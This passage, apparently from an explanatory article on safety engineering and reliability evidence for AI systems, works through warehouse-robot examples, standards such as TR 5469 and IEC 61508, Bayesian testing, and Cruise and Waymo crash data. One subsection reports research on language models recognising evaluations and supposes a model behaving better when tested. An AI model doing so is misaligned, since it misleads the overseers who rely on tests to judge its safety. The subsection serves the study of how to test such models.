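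OpenAI has moved some way towards the established approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It expects it to be hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability. The guidelines address the complaint that safety cases begin too late, but they cover only this kind of training, not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

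OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable, because an engineer who designs a new valve can usually predict its behaviour better than a developer can predict a new model's. But unpredictability is also a reason to keep better records and larger safety margins, and a company can still list hazards and name the person who accepted each remaining risk.

The problem Khlaaf identified is harder for both sides. The traditional definition that Feakins and colleagues quote requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Their example begins with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which specifies neither an application nor an environment. For GPT-6 Cyber and its vetted customers, a developer could specify both. For a model that anyone can use for anything, the developer would have to do what no aircraft maker has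 ever had to do, and show that no application in any environment leads to catastrophe.

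## Designing the system so that failures do not become dangerous

The warehouse company has an easier task than the developer of a general-purpose model, because it knows how much its design has to improve. The camera misses 1,000 people in a million, and the company can tolerate only 5. More training images would help but are unlikely to make one detector 200 times better. The company therefore also has to arrange the warehouse so that a miss seldom hurts anyone.

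Varshney's four strategies for keeping failures from becoming dangerous are inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, describes the order of priority that IEC 61508 gives such measures: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It makes sense to put safe design first because a hazard that has been removed cannot return when a sensor fails or a worker forgets a rule.

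### Removing the hazard

Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate inherently safe design with an airship. Its builders can fill it with hydrogen and install equipment to prevent a fire, or they can leave out the hydrogen. The warehouse could have its cleaners work only while the robots are switched off and charging, so that no camera would have to detect the cleaners.

In machine learning, the hazard may be a misleading pattern in the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read, with input features that cause the outcome. In their project on IBM resignations, they converted decision trees into written rules, which let them notice the misleading contract terms. Causal features also mattered because IBM wanted to keep people by raising salaries, and a feature that is only correlated with resignations does not show whether a raise would work.

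If the warehouse detector had learned to look for reflective jackets, a readable rule would reveal the problem before the detector missed a worker in a dark coat. But nobody can read a rule from the millions of numbers in an image-recognition network, and a simpler model may be less accurate. Software that explains a complex model afterwards is a weaker substitute because, as Varshney and Alemzadeh point out, the explanation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions. The software might highlight a worker's head in 50 images even though the detector still depends on the jacket.

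Deleting a feature may also not remove its effect. Varshney and Alemzadeh studied solar panel loan decisions in rural India, where an applicant's surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Using the surname made predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. Dropping it did not guarantee fairness, because other features may carry the same information. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest adding a safety margin on the model's accuracy for each group.

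### Leaving a margin

A shelf that can hold 900 kilograms, and that the company loads with at most 300, has a *safety factor* of 3 and a *safety margin* of 600 kilograms. The reserve for a detector protects against uncertainty about the conditions in which it will work. Varshney and Alemzadeh call the unknown conditions θ and choose the detector h that minimises

the largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) ÷ R*(θ)

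R(h, θ) is the risk of using detector h in conditions θ, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best possible detector for those conditions. Developers can also minimise the largest difference between these two risks, which corresponds to a margin.

Take two conditions, day and night, and count every miss as equally bad:

| Misses per 1,000 entries | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible for that condition | 0.5 | 2 |
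| Detector 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Detector 2 | 1 | 3 |

Detector 1 is as good as possible by day but five times worse than necessary at night, so its largest ratio is 5. Detector 2 is better by this measure because its ratios are 2 by day and 1.5 at night. If 95 per cent of entries took place by day, ordinary training would choose Detector 1, because it would average 0.975 misses per 1,000 and Detector 2 would average 1.1. If a new shift pattern meant that half of all entries took place at night, Detector 1 would average 5.25 and Detector 2 would average 2.

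This protection results in about 13 per cent more misses under the company's present shift pattern. The method also protects only against conditions that somebody has included in θ, so neither detector has a reserve for a new uniform that nobody thought of.

### Stopping when the camera is unsure

A fuse fails safely because it cuts the current when it melts. A classifier can do something similar with the *reject option*, giving no answer when its confidence is too low. In a loan office, a person then examines the application. The warehouse robot has no time to wait for a person, so it stops.

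If stopping whenever the camera is unsure catches 80 per cent of the misses, the miss rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. For 1,000 robots with 200 entries each a year, that means 40 misses instead of 200, and 4 injuries instead of 20. This is a large improvement for a small software change, but 1 in 5,000 is still 40 times the target.

Stopping whenever a camera reports "unsure" causes some needless stops. If each camera does this for five empty scenes a day, the fleet stops needlessly 5,000 times a day. Narrowing the range that counts as "unsure" reduces the number of stops but increases the number of misses.

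The reject option has a worse weakness, which a very simple detector can illustrate. It uses only the brightness *b* of an object, from 0 to 1. In the training images, patches of empty floor had a brightness between 0.2 and 0.4, and people in reflective jackets between 0.6 and 0.9. After training, the detector calculates

probability of a person = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(b − 0.5)))

The *decision boundary*, where the probability is 50 per cent, is at a brightness of 0.5. The robot stops if the probability is 50 per cent or more. It also stops, as "unsure", if the probability is between 5 and 50 per cent.

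| What is in view | Brightness | Calculated probability of a person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective jacket | 0.75 | 99.3% | Stops |
| Faded jacket | 0.45 | 27% | Stops, unsure |
| Empty floor | 0.30 | 1.8% | Keeps moving |
| Black overalls | 0.05 | 0.01% | Keeps moving |

The reject option protects the worker in the faded jacket, because the jacket's brightness is close to the decision boundary, but it does not protect the cleaner in black overalls. No training image was as dark as the overalls, yet the detector classifies the cleaner as empty floor with higher confidence than it gives real empty floor, because black is further from the boundary than the floor is.

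Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that being close to the decision boundary is a reasonable sign of doubt where there are many training examples, because the boundary there lies where the two classes overlap. Where there are no training examples, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the method, so distance from it is little evidence that a prediction is right. They recommend that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of features, however confident the model is.

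For the simple detector, the robot could stop for any brightness outside 0.2 to 0.9. Real images are harder because nearly every one is new in some detail, so engineers have to decide how unfamiliar a scene must be before the robot stops. A threshold that makes the robot stop for black overalls may also make it stop for a puddle.

The 80 per cent figure can therefore be too high once the warehouse changes. If half of next year's misses involve an unfamiliar uniform, and the reject option catches only 10 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the rest, it will catch 45 per cent overall. If the camera without the reject option still missed 1 in 1,000, the miss rate with the option would be about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 5,000.

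### Training, audits and warnings

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core design, such as staff training, audits and warning signs. One of the two that Varshney and Alemzadeh add for machine learning is software that guides inexperienced people through choosing training data and tests. Such software could warn the warehouse team that none of its images show a person lying down, or that some images appear in both the training and test sets.

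The other is openness, which lets outsiders look for hazards. They need the data as well as the code, because a model's behaviour depends on both. A company may refuse to publish data that gives it a commercial advantage, and a warehouse operator would have to consider the privacy of the workers in its images.

For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating rare events such as noisy sensors or wrong commands from a novice. They also used 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to identify the causes of past incidents and how surgical teams responded. Developers can use these findings to see where the robots most need safeguards, but only for reported kinds of incident.

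A rule against entering the area while the robot moves could reduce injuries in the warehouse more than the reject option. If it reduces entries from 200 to 20 a year, the two measures together reduce the injuries from missed people to 20 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.0004 per robot a year. This is 50 times fewer than before, but still four times the tolerable level. People also tend to stop following rules when they are under pressure to save time, as happened on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and those who break this rule may be in too much of a hurry to watch the robot.

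### What a second camera adds

Adding a second camera could meet the target of no more than 5 misses per million people. If each camera misses 1 person in 1,000, the misses are independent, and the robot stops when either camera reports someone, the pair will miss 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of people, or 1 in a million.

The result is very different if some misses share a cause, such as a power cut or a gap in the training data. Engineers call the shared proportion the *beta factor*. At 5 per cent, the calculation becomes

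both miss = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The pair now misses about 51 people in a million, roughly ten times the target, and the shared cause accounts for 50 of them. A third camera with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 50. To meet the target with two cameras, the company would have to keep the shared proportion to about 0.4 per cent.

Two copies of the same detector probably share much more than 5 per cent of their misses. If they shared 50 per cent, the pair would miss about 500 people in a million, so the second camera would only halve the miss rate.

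Cameras can also miss the same people without sharing a defect, because some people are harder to detect. The original camera misses 1 in 20 cleaners in dark overalls, who make 1 per cent of the entries, and about 1 in 2,000 other people. Even if two such cameras err independently for each person, together they miss

0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

That is 25 people in a million, and nearly all of them are cleaners. An engineer who measured each camera's overall miss rate and multiplied the rates would have predicted 1 in a million.

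Extra cameras also affect the number of needless stops. If each camera wrongly reports a person in 1 per cent of empty scenes, a robot that stops when either of two cameras reports a person will stop needlessly in about 2 per cent of them. With three cameras and a rule that two must agree, the figure falls to about 0.03 per cent. The three would miss about 3 people in a million, so the company gets far fewer needless stops for a small loss of protection. Both calculations assume that the cameras make errors independently, so they do not hold if a shared cause affects several cameras at once.

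Engineers try to reduce shared causes of failure through *diversity*. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented a draft of TR 5469 and listed ways to achieve diversity. Different teams can build the detectors, or the detectors can use different training data, labelling rules, hardware, sensors or kinds of AI. Some of these probably help more than others. Two teams that both photograph workers in daylight may leave the same gap in their training data, whereas a sensor that measures distance is not affected by the colour of someone's overalls. The coming edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common-cause failures in an annex on hardware and system design.

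### A simple guard can beat a better camera

Instead of a second camera, the company could fit a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is ahead and stops the robot when something is too close. The scanner needs no training. Suppose it misses 1 person in 200, perhaps because of awkward angles, and its misses are independent of the camera's. Then the probability that both miss a person is 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million, which just meets the target.

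The scanner alone misses five times as many people as the camera. It is still a better backup for the camera than a second camera that also misses 5 per cent of the people the first one misses. The scanner catches 199 of every 200 people the first camera misses, while the second camera catches about 190.

This result leaves no margin for error. If even 1 per cent of the camera's misses had a cause that also disabled the scanner, that shared cause alone would produce 10 misses in a million. The camera and scanner also use the same brakes. And if the company allots only a third of its total injury allowance to people the system fails to detect, the scanner can miss no more than 1 in 600.

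Egawa and Mariani describe three ways to arrange such protection. In a *back-up*, the system switches from the AI to a simpler conventional function when it detects unsafe conditions. The back-up may perform worse than the AI or just stop the machine. In *supervision*, a conventional function keeps the AI's commands within safe limits. For the robot carrying tall crates, a supervisor could reject any command to brake at more than 1.96 metres per second squared, though the robot would then have to drive more slowly to stop in time. In *redundancy*, several machine-learning components vote or a program combines their results. They recommend redundancy where engineers have neither a conventional back-up nor known safe limits.

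Preferring conventional guards is sensible for warehouse robots, where a simple rule such as "stop if anything is within 2 metres" works well enough. A car on a motorway cannot stop for every object within 2 metres, and a simple rule may not distinguish a child from a plastic bag. Conventional guards are hardest to provide for tasks like this, which are also the ones where people most need AI.

### TR 5469's levels and classes

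ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to develop safety functions. It assigns each use a level according to its effect on the final system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions | The detector that stops the robot |
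| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A program that tells a technician the lens may be dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for the stop function |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Software that plans the robot's routes |
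| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Software that counts pallets |

Level C is easy to overlook. If the route software sends the robot towards a person 20 times a year, and the guard fails once in 10,000 times, the robot will approach someone without a working guard 0.002 times a year on average. An update that finds faster routes through busy aisles could raise the number of approaches to 200 a year, and the number without a working guard to 0.02, even though the guard is as reliable as before.

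TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. A short decision tree might qualify, because engineers can check every rule in it. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods of achieving them. For class III, nobody knows a suitable set of properties and methods.

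For AI that cannot meet the existing standards directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data, and producing outputs. According to Egawa and Mariani, engineers choose desirable properties, such as robustness, and then choose methods and acceptance criteria. At the data stage, the warehouse team might require at least 500 images of people in each posture, though the hard part is justifying that 500 are enough. At the output stage, the team might require the robot to stop for every posture in a separate set of tests.

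A detector's class depends on what its developers can demonstrate, so two companies might put similar detectors in different classes. A company with a class III detector can rely on a conventional guard for safety instead, which moves the detector from level A1 to level C or D.

The scanner that misses 1 person in 200 meets the target only if the company may count the camera's protection too. If the camera's class rules that out, the scanner has to meet the target alone, and it misses 5,000 people in a million instead of 5. The company would then need a much better scanner, or evidence that justifies counting the camera.

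### Where the new standards stand

TR 5469 gives information rather than requirements that a company can claim to meet. ISO/IEC reported that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly prohibited it. Standards writers are now trying to fill this gap.

IEC closed the final vote on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 on 13 November 2026. On 15 November, the new edition was still in development, so the 2010 edition remained in force. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, although it gives the wrong date for an earlier draft.

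The most detailed wording on AI comes from the draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated in February 2025, and the final text may differ:

| Technology class | Position in TR 5469 | Position in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing standards are sufficient | The standard applies |
| II | Engineers need additional methods | The standard applies, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No suitable set of methods is known | The scope does not include the software; a note covers only its hardware |

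The note says that a safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a computer that runs a class III detector as suitable for SIL 2 functions. The rating would cover only failures of the computer, so a buyer could not infer from it whether the detector recognises people who are crouching.

It is less clear how IEC will treat class III in Part 3, which covers software. The scope in IEC's draft applies the standard to class I, then lists classes II and III without stating whether the standard covers them. IEC's list of the main changes in the final draft of Part 3 mentions separate guidance on data-driven systems but does not name AI.

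The route for class II depends on an unfinished document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It takes its title from the 2024 report but is meant to contain requirements. Its third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC publishes its new edition before TS 22440 is ready, a company with a class II detector will know which extra requirements it must meet but will not have their final text.

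ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from random hardware errors, systematic errors or inadequate outputs of AI. Engineers can therefore use one framework to analyse why a vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian, whether the cause was a broken chip or training data that included no wheelchairs.

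### A safe state that was not safe

All these designs need a safe state for the system to enter when something goes wrong. For a surgical robot in the middle of an operation, the options include restarting it or finishing the operation by hand. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that incidents still occur despite such mechanisms. A driverless car that stays in its lane after a collision may be hit by another car or block an ambulance, so pulling over is often safer.

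On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024) presents the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for the companies' boards, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

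The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact. Exponent found that one of the taxi's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not keep track of them. Pulling over was therefore dangerous, even though the taxi had a safe state and a working camera.

An analyst who had listed "pulls over after a collision" as a safe response would have missed this. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or against the car, so the row needed to include that condition and a way to check it. A reject option would have helped only if the software had been uncertain about what kind of collision had occurred. A stricter rule would keep the car still after any collision until a person had looked at the camera images. That would sometimes block traffic, which is usually less harmful than driving over someone.

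In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still in such a case. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would have about 0.4 to 4 such collisions a year.

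## Showing that dangerous failures are rare enough

By calculation, the warehouse camera and laser scanner together miss 5 people in a million, which just meets the company's target. But the calculation holds only if their misses are independent, and the Cruise taxi's design also included a safe state that did not work as intended in practice. The company therefore needs evidence from use.

### The rule of three

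Suppose the company observes n entries and the robot detects everyone. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of detecting one person is 1 − p, and the chance of detecting all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to rule out miss rates that would make such a clean record unlikely. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

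p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n (the *rule of three*). To show that the robot misses at most 5 people in a million, the company needs 3 ÷ 0.000005 = 600,000 entries without a miss. Each robot has 200 entries a year, so this takes 3,000 robot-years, or three years for the fleet of 1,000.

A single miss raises the number of entries required to about 950,000, and even a good system will often miss someone. If the true rate were 1 in a million, five times better than the target, the robots would still have a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one person in 600,000 entries. Detecting a bad system takes much less time. The original camera, which misses 1 person in 1,000, would almost certainly miss someone within 5,000 entries, which the fleet makes in nine days.

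Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 per cent means that, if the failure rate were above the limit, a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit, but that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

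### Targets too strict to test

The strictest target in IEC 61508 for a function in continuous use is one dangerous failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish such low failure rates for critical software. Strigini also co-wrote Zhao's paper, which uses the term "ultra-high reliability" for such requirements.

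Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. A company would have to drive its self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If some deaths do occur, showing that the cars' death rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

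These limits apply to testing a whole system for a very rare event. A company can still test a part that fails more often. The scanner, for example, is allowed to miss 1 in 200 people, and 600 trials without a miss would show that it meets that target. The difficulty returns when the company multiplies the scanner's miss rate by the camera's, because it then has to show that the two fail independently.

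### Trials that repeat each other

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose 20 regular workers make all the entries into each robot's area, and a worker's height and clothing determine whether the camera always detects or always misses that person. The company then has 20,000 independent trials, one per worker, however often each worker walks in. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 20,000, or 150 in a million, which is 30 times the target.

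In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined a safety system for a nuclear plant and found that assuming test results are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Software with too high a failure probability may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing, because successes tend to follow successes.

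*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under some assumptions, further success can even lower confidence in the system. If the initial evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence must eventually fall as the clean record grows, because an extremely long clean record may fit a system with strongly linked results better than one that is simply reliable. Most assessors would probably find this worst case too pessimistic, but it shows why counting entries is not enough. The warehouse company should also count how many different people, uniforms and lighting conditions those entries included.

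### Tests that differ from use

The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. Instead of waiting three years, the company could pay people to walk in front of a robot. At one entry a minute for eight hours a day, 600,000 entries would take 1,250 working days. But people who know they are taking part in a test walk upright and look at the robot, and few of them crouch to pick up a dropped glove.

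Conditions can also change after the test. Suppose the company completes its 600,000 entries in summer. In winter, 1 entry in 100 is by someone in a hooded coat, and the robot misses 1 in 100 of these entries. That adds 100 misses per million entries, 20 times the target, and nothing in the summer record indicated this. Engineers call such a change *distribution shift*.

Updates have a similar effect, because a record covers only the version that produced it. If the company retrains its detector every three months, each version has only about 50,000 entries. Even without a miss, the upper limit is 60 in a million, 12 times the target. The company could stop retraining, but then it could not fix the problem with hooded coats.

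McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineering focuses on the decision to deploy a system and examines later updates less closely. They contrast this with general-purpose models, which developers change much more often and users can also adapt. A safety case for such a model needs to state which version each result came from.

### Models that recognise a test

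Unlike a camera, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly tidy scenario. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test underestimates its failure rate.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test item as more likely to come from a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human baseline was 92 per cent. Newer models may do better. The study doesn't show how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

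If a model can recognise tests, the upper limit given by the rule of three can rise sharply. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 600,000 clean results, only 60,000 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit is 50 failures in a million instead of 5. If the model recognised every test, even a billion clean results would provide no such evidence. More testing of the same kind cannot solve this problem, so developers have to build tests from real conversations, check whether the model's behaviour changes when it has reason to suspect a test, and monitor real use.

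### Why hardware statistics do not carry over

Engineers can often avoid long tests of hardware by using records of how similar parts have failed. If 1,000 image sensors run for a year and 2 fail, the failure rate is about 1 per 500 sensor-years, and the next batch will probably fail at a similar rate. The calculation works because each sensor wears out separately.

If one copy of a trained detector misses a crouching worker in a photograph, every other copy will miss the same worker, so testing a thousand copies on that photograph gives the company no more information than testing one. ISO 26262, as quoted in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes such a failure as having a "certain cause that can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of other relevant factors.

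The failure rate of software therefore also depends on its surroundings. If 1 in 10,000 people entering a warehouse is crouching, a detector that misses everyone who crouches and nobody else will miss 100 people in a million. In a stockroom with low shelves, where 1 in 50 is crouching, the same detector will miss 20,000 in a million.

Khlaaf rejects random-failure rates for software, but Zhao and colleagues note that IEC 61508 itself allows "proven in use" arguments, which rely on a system's operating record. These positions are partly compatible. An operating record can show how often this detector misses people in this warehouse, as long as neither changes. It cannot provide a failure rate for the detector that a buyer could look up in a catalogue, and it may not reveal which defect caused a miss.

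### Careful development as a substitute

IEC 61508 controls software defects mainly through its development rules, which call for more demanding methods of specification, coding, review and testing at stricter safety integrity levels. McDermid and colleagues describe the general principle as more rigour and deeper verification where failure would have worse consequences. ISO 26262 works similarly. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), it calls for written safety requirements for the software, verification of each unit, and tests of the integrated whole.

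Careful work should leave fewer defects, though it doesn't by itself show how many remain. Relying on it is a reasonable compromise for ordinary software, because an engineer can write a requirement such as "stop the motor if the scanner reads less than 2 metres", find the lines of code that implement it, and check them.

For a trained detector, the same steps reveal much less. Nobody can specify in pixels what every person looks like, so the training images largely take the place of a specification. A reviewer can check every line of the program that runs the neural network without learning whether the detector will recognise someone crouching, because that depends on millions of numbers set by training. Testers of ordinary software often check that their tests have run every branch of the code. Processing a single photograph may run nearly all of a network's code, so this measure can reach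 100 per cent after tests on images of only one person.

Rigour still helps with collecting and labelling the data and with the conventional software around the detector, but it supports a much weaker conclusion about the detector's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues observe that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. Companies therefore have to rely on testing most for these systems, even though their failures are the hardest to test for.

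### Combining earlier evidence with a test

The rule of three leaves out everything the company knew before its test, such as whether engineers had verified a simple scanner and kept the robots slow. *Bayesian* methods include this evidence in a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which they update with each test result.

A full prior requires a probability for every possible miss rate, which nobody in the warehouse could justify. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve, but with few or no failures in the data, the answer may depend mostly on the curve. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the company states only how confident it is that the system meets one goal. Analysts then use whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

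For a test without failures, Zhao and colleagues' result gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the engineering goal, θ is the confidence before the test that the system meets that goal, p is the limit the company wants to prove, and n is the number of entries without a miss. In the worst case, a system that does not meet the goal has a failure rate just above p, where a test is least likely to expose it.

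Suppose the company is 90 per cent confident that its camera and a better scanner together miss at most 0.5 people in a million, and it wants 95 per cent confidence in the limit of 5 in a million. It tries 166,000 entries. A system that just meets the goal has a 92 per cent chance of getting through them without a miss, and one just above the limit has a 44 per cent chance. The calculation is

0.9 × 0.92 ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 0.95

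The company needs 166,000 entries instead of 600,000, which its fleet would complete in ten months. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Entries needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 166,000 |
| 50% | 654,000 |
| 10% | 1.14 million |

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues used the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. A company that began 90 per cent confident that its cars met that goal would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, instead of RAND's 275 million. A company that began 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

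The 90 per cent prior in the warehouse example needs to be justified, because the test raised confidence only to 95 per cent, so most of that confidence came from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, met their goals. This may be possible for a simple scanner with a long history, but a new kind of detector has few comparable predecessors. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work, described the problem of justifying strong enough priors for self-driving cars as unsolved.

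The method also requires far more driving after a death. To support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles, a company with 90 per cent prior confidence would need about 190 million miles if nobody died, but 3.9 billion after one death. The company's prior belief was only that the cars were probably very safe, which gives no reason to treat the death as an exception, though the increase may seem harsh to a company that attributes the death to bad luck.

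Conservative Bayesian inference can also give a new version partial credit for the old one's record. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. How many more miles version B needs depends on how confident the company is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles B needs without a death |
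|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. In the last row, B needs more miles than A did because the company began with 90 per cent confidence that A met the very strict goal, but its confidence in B rests on the weaker claim that B is probably no worse than A. A developer who routinely assumes that an update can only have improved the car is using the first row, and would have to justify being 100 per cent confident that B is no worse than A.

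Assessors who try to be cautious can still be too optimistic, because the worst prior for one question, such as whether the miss rate is below a limit, may be too favourable for another, such as the expected miss rate. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst case for the chance that the software will get through a future period without failing, which matters more directly to an operator.

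### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have the largest public record of this kind. The newest independent analysis is *Rise of the machines*, from IIHS (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compares about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. The data cover 2021 to 2024 and exclude freeways. The study is a preprint, so peer review may still change it.

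Waymo had to report many scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. If two of the three researchers agreed on a case, it was settled, and all three discussed the rest. They counted 64 crashes in driverless operation that a reasonable person would have reported.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
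|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Crash with a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 | No interval given |

The evidence on injuries is strong, because Waymo's rate was about a third of the human rate even at the unfavourable end of the interval. The cyclist row is based on only three Waymo crashes, so the true rate could be well below or well above the human one. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, so another city may not see similar results.

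Waymo publishes its own comparison, using the method from its researchers' peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles and 0.67 injury crashes per million, against 3.77 for human drivers. Both rates are more than twice those of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's human rate includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive, and its count of its own cars' crashes includes injuries too minor for the IIHS researchers to consider reportable. The ratio of the driverless rate to the human rate is nevertheless almost the same, at 0.18 for Waymo and 0.19 for Teoh and colleagues, so the result doesn't depend much on these choices.

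### Is the comparison fair?

The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A lower rate than theirs shows an improvement on present traffic, but a careful driver in a new car might do as well as Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers in the latest generation of cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. This only partly addresses the problem, because nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone.

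Waymo may also have driven more on slow streets, where crashes hurt fewer people. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS data occurred where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. The researchers could not correct for any difference in roads because they did not have mileage broken down by speed limit.

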